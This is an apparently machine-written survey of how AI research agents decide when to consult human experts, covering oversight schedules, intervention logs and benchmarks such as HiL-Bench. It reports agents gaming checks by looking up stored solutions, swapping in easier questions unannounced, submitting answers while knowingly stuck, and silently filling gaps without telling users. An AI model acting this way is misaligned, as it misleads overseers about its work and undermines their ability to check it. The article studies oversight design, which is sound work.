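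People who receive too many alerts may start to ignore them, a problem known in medicine as alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the software also warned about minor risks. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. An AI scientist that asks about the same harmless step in every run could similarly train its reviewers to ignore its requests.

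### What people did in three logged projects

Records of long projects show which interventions people found necessary. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that studied how molecules on the surface of copper-zinc alloys change which metal is at the surface. Over about two weeks, the system made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times.

In four of these interventions, people corrected technical problems, such as how the system resumed an interrupted calculation or assigned jobs to hardware. The system stored each correction as a reusable skill, and none of the four problems came back during the project. The other 12 interventions were the initial specification, two changes of goal, and nine approvals or escalations at points where the research could go in different directions, such as whether to spend computing time on a new series of calculations. A second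 project would presumably need its own decisions of this kind, but not the same technical fixes. The expert's workload should therefore fall after the first few projects and then level off, although one project is too little evidence to show by how much.

An auditing agent also checked the draft. The draft's main claim was that the shape of the metal surface reversed the effect of one molecule. The agent found that the two surfaces also differed in how much of the molecule covered them, and new calculations at matched coverage proved the claim wrong. If an automated check can catch such errors, the expert can spend more time considering what to study next.

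Sometimes the most useful intervention is to reduce checking. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight projects in which agents developed algorithms for designing computer chips. In the project on logic circuits, four of the 16 interventions selected for analysis cut back reviews or procedures that had displaced the research. In one, a person told the agents to review only important issues. In another, a person exempted a purely theoretical task from a rule that required experiments first. Because Zhu and colleagues chose which interventions to analyse, four in 16 isn't an estimate of how often this happens.

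Technical advice from people had mixed results. A suggestion to process decisions in batches led to a useful tool, but one about electrical resistance and capacitance brought no improvement in another project. People also rejected results when the original question had been replaced with an easier one without notice. Zhu and colleagues judged a check by whether it could change the next decision, which is also a sensible test for a consultation. One of their agents passed hundreds of automatic checks by looking up stored solutions, and its lack of a general method became clear only when it was given inputs missing from its archive.

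Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, list every human intervention in a project of about ten weeks and 100 experiments. The agent was designing an image-recognition model, and people intervened only nine times:

- They issued the research brief at the start and closed the project at the end.
- They fixed a reliability problem by telling the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of checking on it repeatedly.
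- They gave it access to the literature, and later made it read its full research log at the start of each session.
- They moved it to larger problems twice.
- They told it to try structural changes when progress had stalled, and later asked for bolder ideas.

None of the nine interventions was an approval of an individual experiment, but the low count understates how much people shaped the work. When they asked for bolder ideas, they included five example directions, and the agent went on to try versions of all five. People also noticed that the agent was stuck and changed what it could do. Progress resumed after a long plateau around the time the agent gained access to the literature, though other changes happened then too. A laboratory that measures oversight by counting interventions would miss this influence, because one broad instruction can have more effect than dozens of approvals.

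### Relaxing the schedule as a track record builds up

An agent that has repeatedly handled a kind of decision well should need less supervision for it. Bayesian optimisation has the clearest theory of how to reduce supervision. It uses a statistical model to predict the results of possible experiments and estimate how uncertain each prediction is, then chooses the next experiment based on both. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, describes how an expert can reject the proposed experiment. The expert can review proposals in every round, only when the model is uncertain, or only when several experiments look equally promising.

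Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimization in Collaboration with Human Experts*, prove that the need for expert input can fall over time. In their method, the expert accepts or rejects proposed experiments, and the total number of judgements grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the total grew with the square root, for instance, the expert would make 10 judgements in the first 100 rounds and 100 in the first 10,000, so the rate would fall from one round in ten to one in a hundred. The method also uses the data to adjust how much weight it gives the expert's judgements. Even if the advice is deliberately bad, the method's long-run rate of improvement is no worse than it would be without an expert.

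*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) instead uses a timetable to reduce the expert's influence, which fades with the square of the number of rounds whether the advice was good or bad. This also protects against bad advice in the long run, but a laboratory that can run only 20 experiments may finish before the protection takes effect. It also discards the advice of an expert who keeps being right.

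Both methods work on one well-defined problem where every round produces a measurement. An AI scientist makes many kinds of decisions and often learns much later whether they were right, so it needs a separate track record for each kind.

A medical pilot in Utah reduces physician review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after they are made. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

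If 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 without errors it could be as high as about 0.6% (both with 95% confidence). That may be good enough for acne cream, where mistakes are usually minor and a doctor can correct them later. Steps that could cause irreversible harm should still require approval, even after a long record without errors.

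These limits also assume that the reviewer catches every error. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the true error rate could still be about 22% after 100 cases with no errors found. A laboratory should therefore test its reviewers with planted errors before relaxing its schedule.

### When to tighten it again

A new model, new tools, a new type of problem or a change of scale should move the agent back to an earlier stage, because its old record no longer describes what it does. Safdar and Saadeldin found that their agent carried decisions from small tests into much larger ones, and they propose rechecking them at each new scale.

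Errors found in the sampled reviews are another reason to tighten oversight, but a small sample can take time to reveal a problem. If an expert checks 20 decisions a week and the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the expert has a 64% chance of finding at least one error in a given week and a 95% chance over three weeks. Even at the old rate, the expert would find at least one error in 18% of weeks, so a single minor error shouldn't trigger a full return to prior approval, though a single serious one should.

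Claude Code automatically goes back to asking the user for permission if its automated check blocks three of the agent's actions in a row or 20 in a session. An AI scientist could likewise go back to asking for permission after several rejected plans or failed experiments, without waiting for the next weekly sample.

If the reviewers start missing planted errors, more approval requests will probably make the problem worse. The laboratory should first send them fewer requests or bring in another expert. For the same reason, when a decision goes wrong, it should tighten approval only for that kind of decision. If the laboratory responded to one bad choice of assay by requiring approval for every step again, the biologist's load could easily rise from three requests an hour to five, and the next faulty assay would wait 50 minutes for a reviewer with less time to read it.

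## Testing whether agents ask at the right time

To test whether an agent asks when it should, a researcher has to create a situation in which it needs to. In the compound example, the researcher could give the agent both tissue datasets but remove every hint that the antibody used for the protein data works badly in kidney tissue. Only the kidney biologist can supply that fact, so its absence is a blocker, meaning a gap or contradiction that the agent can't resolve without asking someone.

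The test also needs someone to answer the agent's questions. Experts are expensive, so most tests use a simulated expert, which is a language model or script that holds the missing facts. The test must also penalize needless questions, because otherwise the agent's best strategy would be to ask about everything.

The researcher then runs the same task two other ways for comparison. In one, the agent gets the antibody fact at the start, and if it still chooses the wrong compound, its reasoning is at fault. In the other, the agent cannot ask, and if it reliably chooses the right compound anyway, it didn't need the biologist. The main run measures asking only if the agent usually succeeds with the fact and fails without it.

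### HiL-Bench

Researchers at the data company Scale AI followed this design in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published in April 2026. They took 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks. Half are software repairs, and half are questions that the agent answers by writing a database query in the language SQL. Annotators planted 1,131 blockers, three to five per task:

- 42% are missing information. One question asks about "quick pit stops" without defining quick.
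- 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which different people would list differently.
- 22% are contradictions. One question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

Each blocker has one exact answer, which the agent can't guess or look up. The team kept a task only if agents passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model came close to 90% with all the answers provided.

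Most blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the databases, but 11% when it had no access to them. The same is often true in research. For example, the conflict between the two tissue datasets appears only after the agent has opened both.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions the model accepted were valid, but it also rejected about 9% of valid questions, which could lead the agent to drop a point that matters.

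The main score, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value, so the agent scores 14.5%. An ordinary average would give it 44%. An agent therefore can't get a good Ask-F1 score by flooding the expert with questions.

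The table shows the results for four models. A model passes a task if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
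| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The fall in pass rates makes the models look worse at noticing gaps than they are, because an agent normally has to resolve every blocker to pass. Claude resolved 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks, which average four blockers each. If it resolved each blocker independently with that probability, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs for 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39%. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 a pass rate below 1%, but its actual rate was 17%, so its useful questions were probably concentrated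 in a minority of tasks.

All four models did worse on the software tasks. The researchers attribute this to the models knowing common engineering practice so well that they fill a gap with the usual solution. The gap is easier to notice in a database question that depends on an organisation's own definitions. If they are right, an AI scientist may be most likely to miss a gap in a routine procedure, where a textbook value looks good enough.

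Every task contains at least three blockers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can refrain from asking questions when a brief is complete. The precision score penalizes irrelevant questions, but an agent that always assumes something is missing would be right on every task.

### How the agents failed

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type of mistake. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs, and giving them someone to ask changed little because they seldom noticed that anything was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience to represent "stable economic conditions", even though it had been told in the supplied notes that the database had no such column.

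Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. When it had nobody to ask, it did this in 9 of the 20 SQL failures (45%) in which it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information. When it could ask someone, it still knowingly submitted an answer while stuck in 8 of 20.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often explored a database at length without running the query it needed. Once it could ask, it ran the query more often, though frequently with mistakes.

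These problems need different remedies. An agent that doesn't notice gaps in its knowledge needs an outside check, such as a list of facts it must confirm before an expensive step. If an agent notices a gap but carries on, the workflow can search its reasoning for expressions of doubt and turn them into requests.

### Training an agent to ask

The Scale AI team also trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, by reinforcement learning. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a run, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found, up to 1 point.

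In a task with four blockers, this scoring gives 0.55 points (0.3 plus 0.25) for a question that finds a new one, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a blocker. That threshold would be far too low for a busy biologist, but a laboratory could raise it by increasing the penalty.

The team trained one version of the model on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass rates all improved. Each version also improved on the kind of task it had not trained on, though by less. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone.

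Part of the transfer could come from a simpler lesson, that tasks of this sort always have several gaps. The model may have learned this because both kinds of task use the same tool and the same simulated expert, and each task has three to five blockers. Testing the model on tasks with complete briefs would help show which lesson it learned.

### Scores of newer models

Scores on Scale AI's public ranking for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* have risen a lot since April. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 62.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%. The margins of error are between four and six points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

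These scores are unlabeled in the ranking but appear to be pass rates, because those for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex are within a point of the paper's pass rates. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in the ranking but 24% in the paper, with no explanation in the ranking. It is therefore safer to compare models within the ranking, where Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6.

The best models now pass about as many tasks when they have to ask as the April models did with full information (75% to 89%). Emami and colleagues' remark that agents mostly don't know when to ask is therefore out of date for the best models on tasks like these. But a model can raise its pass rate by asking many more questions, which only Ask-F1 would show. Developers could also have trained their models on the 200 of the 300 tasks that are public.

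### When example files replace the expert

HiL-Bench uses only blockers that an agent can't look up. In real research, the agent often has files from similar projects, and it may copy from them instead of asking.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* using GEOS, which simulates underground processes such as carbon dioxide storage in rock. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned a written brief into simulation input files. The team scored the files from 0 to 1 by their similarity to a correct set.

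For eight tasks, the team wrote two shorter versions of the brief. The medium version left out 89 values, all of them software defaults or standard numerical settings. The hard version also left out physical quantities that an expert might infer, such as viscosity and porosity, for a total of 184 missing values. Both versions kept everything that defined the problem, including the geometry and the applied loads.

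The agent could call a tool named consult_supervisor. The supervisor was another copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the full brief and was told to answer only what the agent asked. In 32 runs, the agent's prompt warned that each call took up the researcher's time and told it to infer missing values when it could. The agent used the tool once across all of them. The team then removed that advice and presented asking and inferring as equally acceptable, and the agent again used the tool once in 32 runs.

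Scores with and without the tool differed by at most one point on a 100-point scale. The agent almost never received an answer from the supervisor, so this comparison does not measure the value of the supervisor's answers.

Ho and colleagues think the agent used the example files supplied with GEOS in place of the supervisor. It read or searched them between 142 and 404 times in each set of eight runs. For one of the hard briefs, 15 of the 26 missing values appeared somewhere in those files, and the missing viscosity appeared in 210 other examples. They conclude that a test of asking must remove such sources, or it will measure how well the agent can find a substitute.

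The files may explain why the agent didn't ask, but were probably not an adequate substitute for asking. The missing porosity value appeared in only eight examples, and nothing marked it as the right value for this task. With a validator and a short guide to GEOS, the agent scored about 0.83 on the shortened briefs, compared with 0.92 on full ones. The supervisor could have supplied the missing values, so asking would probably have raised the lower score somewhat. The comparison is rough because the 0.92 comes from 17 tasks run three times and the 0.83 from eight tasks run once.

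The agent may also have ignored an unfamiliar tool. In earlier experiments by the same team, it had a working tool for looking up notes on GEOS but never called it. The notes helped only when the team put them directly into the prompt. Ho and colleagues propose blocking every example that involves the same physics as the task. If the agent then asked more often, that would support their explanation, but they have not yet run this test.

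A laboratory could require its agent to list every value it copied from an earlier project. An expert could check the list in a few minutes, even if the agent had not asked about any of the values.

### Asking before every action

Emami and colleagues instead made an agent ask constantly, which produced the 92 questions described earlier. They used GPT-5-mini on ten tasks from the AstaBench benchmark suite, each going from an idea to a finished research report.

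| Condition | Questions in ten tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for asking | 0 | 0.39 |
| Tool, with encouragement to seek feedback | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tool, with an instruction to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

When the agent was only encouraged to ask questions, it asked one question across ten tasks. When it lacked a critical resource, it tended to make an assumption instead of asking. A single question is unlikely to have changed the average score much, so the drop from 0.39 to 0.36 is probably due to chance or the longer prompt.

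The drop to 0.24 is larger, but the automatic replies only told the agent to continue, so the experiment measured what happens when an agent keeps stopping to ask questions and learns nothing new. It doesn't show that expert help makes research worse. To measure the effect of real help, the researchers would have to give the agent useful answers and compare the results with runs in which it had the same information from the start.

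The tasks have no planted blockers either, so the right number of questions is unknown. One question in ten tasks may have been too few.

### Scientific benchmarks that include asking

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from scientific requests, with 1,142 cases in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. About half lack information that a careful assistant would ask for, and the rest contain a contradiction. For example, a request to simulate flow past a cylinder might leave out the Reynolds number, which helps determine whether a flow is smooth or turbulent. An agent that guesses it may run a technically correct simulation of the wrong kind of flow.

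The model can ask one question per turn and has 11 turns to produce a complete specification of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers from a hidden version of the request that has no gaps or contradictions. The main score counts a case only if the final specification is right and the model discussed every planted problem with the user.

By this standard, GPT-5.2 resolved 52.7% of the cases with missing information, the best of five models. In fluid mechanics, no model exceeded 29.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on contradictions, with 82.7%. Models were weakest at choosing numerical methods and solvers, getting only about 10% to 21% right.

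Models also reached correct specifications without telling the user that they had filled a gap or removed a contradiction. On average, this happened in 8.2% of cases with missing information and 14.7% of cases with contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly repaired 31.5% of the contradictory requests about differential equations but never discussed all the problems with the user. Somasekharan and colleagues count silent repairs as failures because a scientist can't check an assumption they don't know about. This rule is sensible for research because an assumption that happens to be right in one project may be reused in another where it is wrong.

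The scores are less precise than they look because the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human raters on the main score only 71% of the time in a sample of 80 cases. The instructions also told the models to look for gaps and contradictions, so the results show how well they ask when reminded to. The main score does not penalize extra questions, although the number of turns is limited.

*PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included 40 of these cases in its 200 tasks and tested newer models. In the cases with missing information, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained 99% of the missing facts on average, GPT-6 Astra 89% and GPT-5 nano 63%. These figures are not comparable with the 52.7% above because they are based on partial credit for each fact, whereas the earlier score required all of them. An agent with an independent 89% chance of obtaining each of four missing facts would obtain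 all four only about 63% of the time.

The agent and the simulated researcher also ran on the same model, which may make it easier for them to interpret each other's messages. In the other 160 tasks, the agent had to present its plan and results for review, so those tasks test how an agent responds to feedback but not whether it knows when to seek it.

GPT-6 Astra sometimes failed cases with missing information even after obtaining every fact it needed. These cases made up 20% to 42% of its failures, depending on which simulated researcher it worked with. A test that scores only the agent's questions would count those runs as successes.

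*Ambig-DS* (2026) tests data-science agents on tasks that can be framed in more than one way, and *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies how research agents handle vague queries. *AM-Bench* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to find requests for clarification in the logs of each run. This method can also catch questions an agent asks in ordinary text instead of through a tool.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

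In this invented example, two agents each face 100 blockers spread evenly over 25 tasks. Agent X asks few questions and chooses them well. Agent Y asks more than three times as many, and over half of them are irrelevant. As in the earlier queue example, a question costs $20 and takes ten minutes of an expert's time, and a missed blocker leads to a mistake that costs $1,000.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
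|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 60 | 200 |
| Blockers resolved, one relevant question each | 54 | 90 |
| Precision | 90% | 45% |
| Recall | 54% | 90% |
| Ask-F1 | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Cost of questions | $1,200 | $4,000 |
| Cost of missed blockers | $46,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $47,200 | $14,000 |

Ask-F1 ranks X first, but X's cost-weighted error, which adds up questions and mistakes weighted by how bad each is, is more than three times Y's. Y's 140 extra questions prevent 36 mistakes, so Y is the better choice whenever a mistake is worse than about four questions. Ask-F1 does not account for how much worse a mistake is than a question. It is a good measure for comparing models in general, but a laboratory that knows roughly how bad its mistakes are should use cost-weighted error instead. That measure also follows directly from the decision rule, and it can give more weight to a ruined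 biopsy sample than to a wrong figure caption.

Y also uses fewer expert minutes per accepted result. If a task succeeds only when the agent resolves all four of its blockers, and the chance of resolving each one is independent of the others, X completes about two of the 25 tasks and Y about 16, so X uses 282 minutes of expert time per completed task and Y uses 122. This measure is useful for planning an expert's week, but an agent that never asked and completed one easy task would get a perfect score. It should therefore be reported with the number of completed tasks and include the time experts spend reviewing results.

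Models can rank differently on Ask-F1 and task pass rate. In the HiL-Bench paper, Kimi K2.6 has a higher Ask-F1 than GLM-5.1 (40% against 30%), but GLM-5.1 passes more tasks (21% against 15%).

For escalation, a more natural measure is the agent's error rate on the decisions it makes alone. An agent can lower this rate by escalating all but the easiest decisions, so the tester varies the asking threshold and plots the error rate against the share of decisions the agent makes alone. A laboratory whose experts can take 20% of the decisions would compare agents at the point where each handles 80% alone. The plot doesn't show whether the agent asks clear questions or uses the answers well, so the plot is less suitable for testing consultation.

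None of these measures is suitable for testing approval. If a step requires permission, the test is whether the agent ever took it without permission, and a high average score can't make up for one unapproved step.

Ask-F1 also doesn't measure when an agent asks a question. An agent that asks about the tubule cells after the laboratory has made compound A gets the same credit as one that asks before. Cost-weighted error can reflect the difference if the tester includes the money already spent.

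### Simulated experts

A simulated expert makes a test cheap and repeatable but removes much of what makes real consultation difficult. Like the script in the AutoResearchClaw comparison, the model behind ask_human is always available and is not affected by fatigue. It also has a correct answer to every blocker. An agent that does well with this expert may ask too often when a real biologist is busy, or accept an answer it should have checked.

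Simulated experts can also be less helpful than people. A biologist who received a vague question about the protein data might reply, "I don't know what you mean, but don't trust that antibody." Ask_human would return "irrelevant question", and the GEOS supervisor had instructions not to volunteer information. Tests like these may underestimate how much an agent could gain from asking a real expert a vague question.

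The simulator's knowledge also matters. In HiL-Bench, the simulator has only the facts that the test will score, so any useful reply tells the agent that it has found a blocker. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of business projects, avoids this. Its simulated customer has all the information about the project but doesn't know which missing facts the benchmark treats as important, so it can answer an unimportant question as readily as a crucial one, as a real person would.

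Somasekharan and colleagues had three different models simulate the user on 80 cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The main score ranged only from 42.5% to 46.2%, so the choice of simulator model made little difference. But all three simulators had the same reference answers and instructions, so the test doesn't show that a scientist would produce the same result.

Wu and colleagues instead varied the researcher's character by giving the simulator one of four profiles, such as an engineer who explains things in detail in Russian or a business specialist who writes briefly in Hindi. For 20 of the 23 model configurations, the average score with a profile was within three points of the score without one. GPT-5.5 lost about six points, and GPT-5 mini gained about five. These models had only one run per task, so some of this variation is probably chance.

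The profiles changed the researcher's background and manner but not the facts. A harder test would make the expert wrong 10% of the time, delay some replies by a day and leave others unanswered. A tester could easily add these changes to an existing simulator, and they would show whether an agent checks doubtful answers and what it does while it waits.

### Tests with real scientists

Few experiments have had agents ask real people their own questions. In the AHCE study, ten people answered an agent's questions, but the task was set in Minecraft. In Agent Laboratory's co-pilot mode, real researchers gave feedback after fixed stages, so the agent didn't have to decide when to ask. People made real decisions in the logged projects on alloys, chip design and image recognition, but nobody repeated those projects without human decisions.

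Scientists also took part in the benchmarks, but the agents did not consult them. Specialists reviewed the cases for Somasekharan and colleagues. In the GEOS study, two geoscientists wrote input files for comparison with the agent's. One of them needed about three hours to reach a quality that the agent reached in about five minutes. Someone that much slower at writing the files might still know the correct permeability where the agent had copied a value from the wrong example.

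Emami and colleagues also collect published cases in which scientists worked with agents, including the complexity theorist who corrected a false assumption in Gemini's proof. These cases show that experts can make important contributions, but they don't show how often this happens, because people are more likely to publish collaborations that went well. Emami and colleagues blame the shortage of rigorous studies partly on their cost and partly on incentives that favour research on autonomous agents.

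A laboratory could run a small test with finished projects. It could choose 20 in which an expert's remark changed a decision, remove the remark from the files and let an agent make the decision again. A scientist would answer the agent's questions, and the laboratory would record the waiting time, the minutes spent and any wrong answers. It should also run each project with the remark included and with nobody to ask, and add 20 projects in which nothing is missing.

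If the agent asked two questions per project at ten minutes each, the 40 projects would take just over 13 hours of expert time. If it asked the necessary question in 10 of the 20 projects with a gap, its true rate of asking could still be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The test would be precise enough to identify an agent that almost never asks, like the one in the GEOS study, but not to choose between two good agents.
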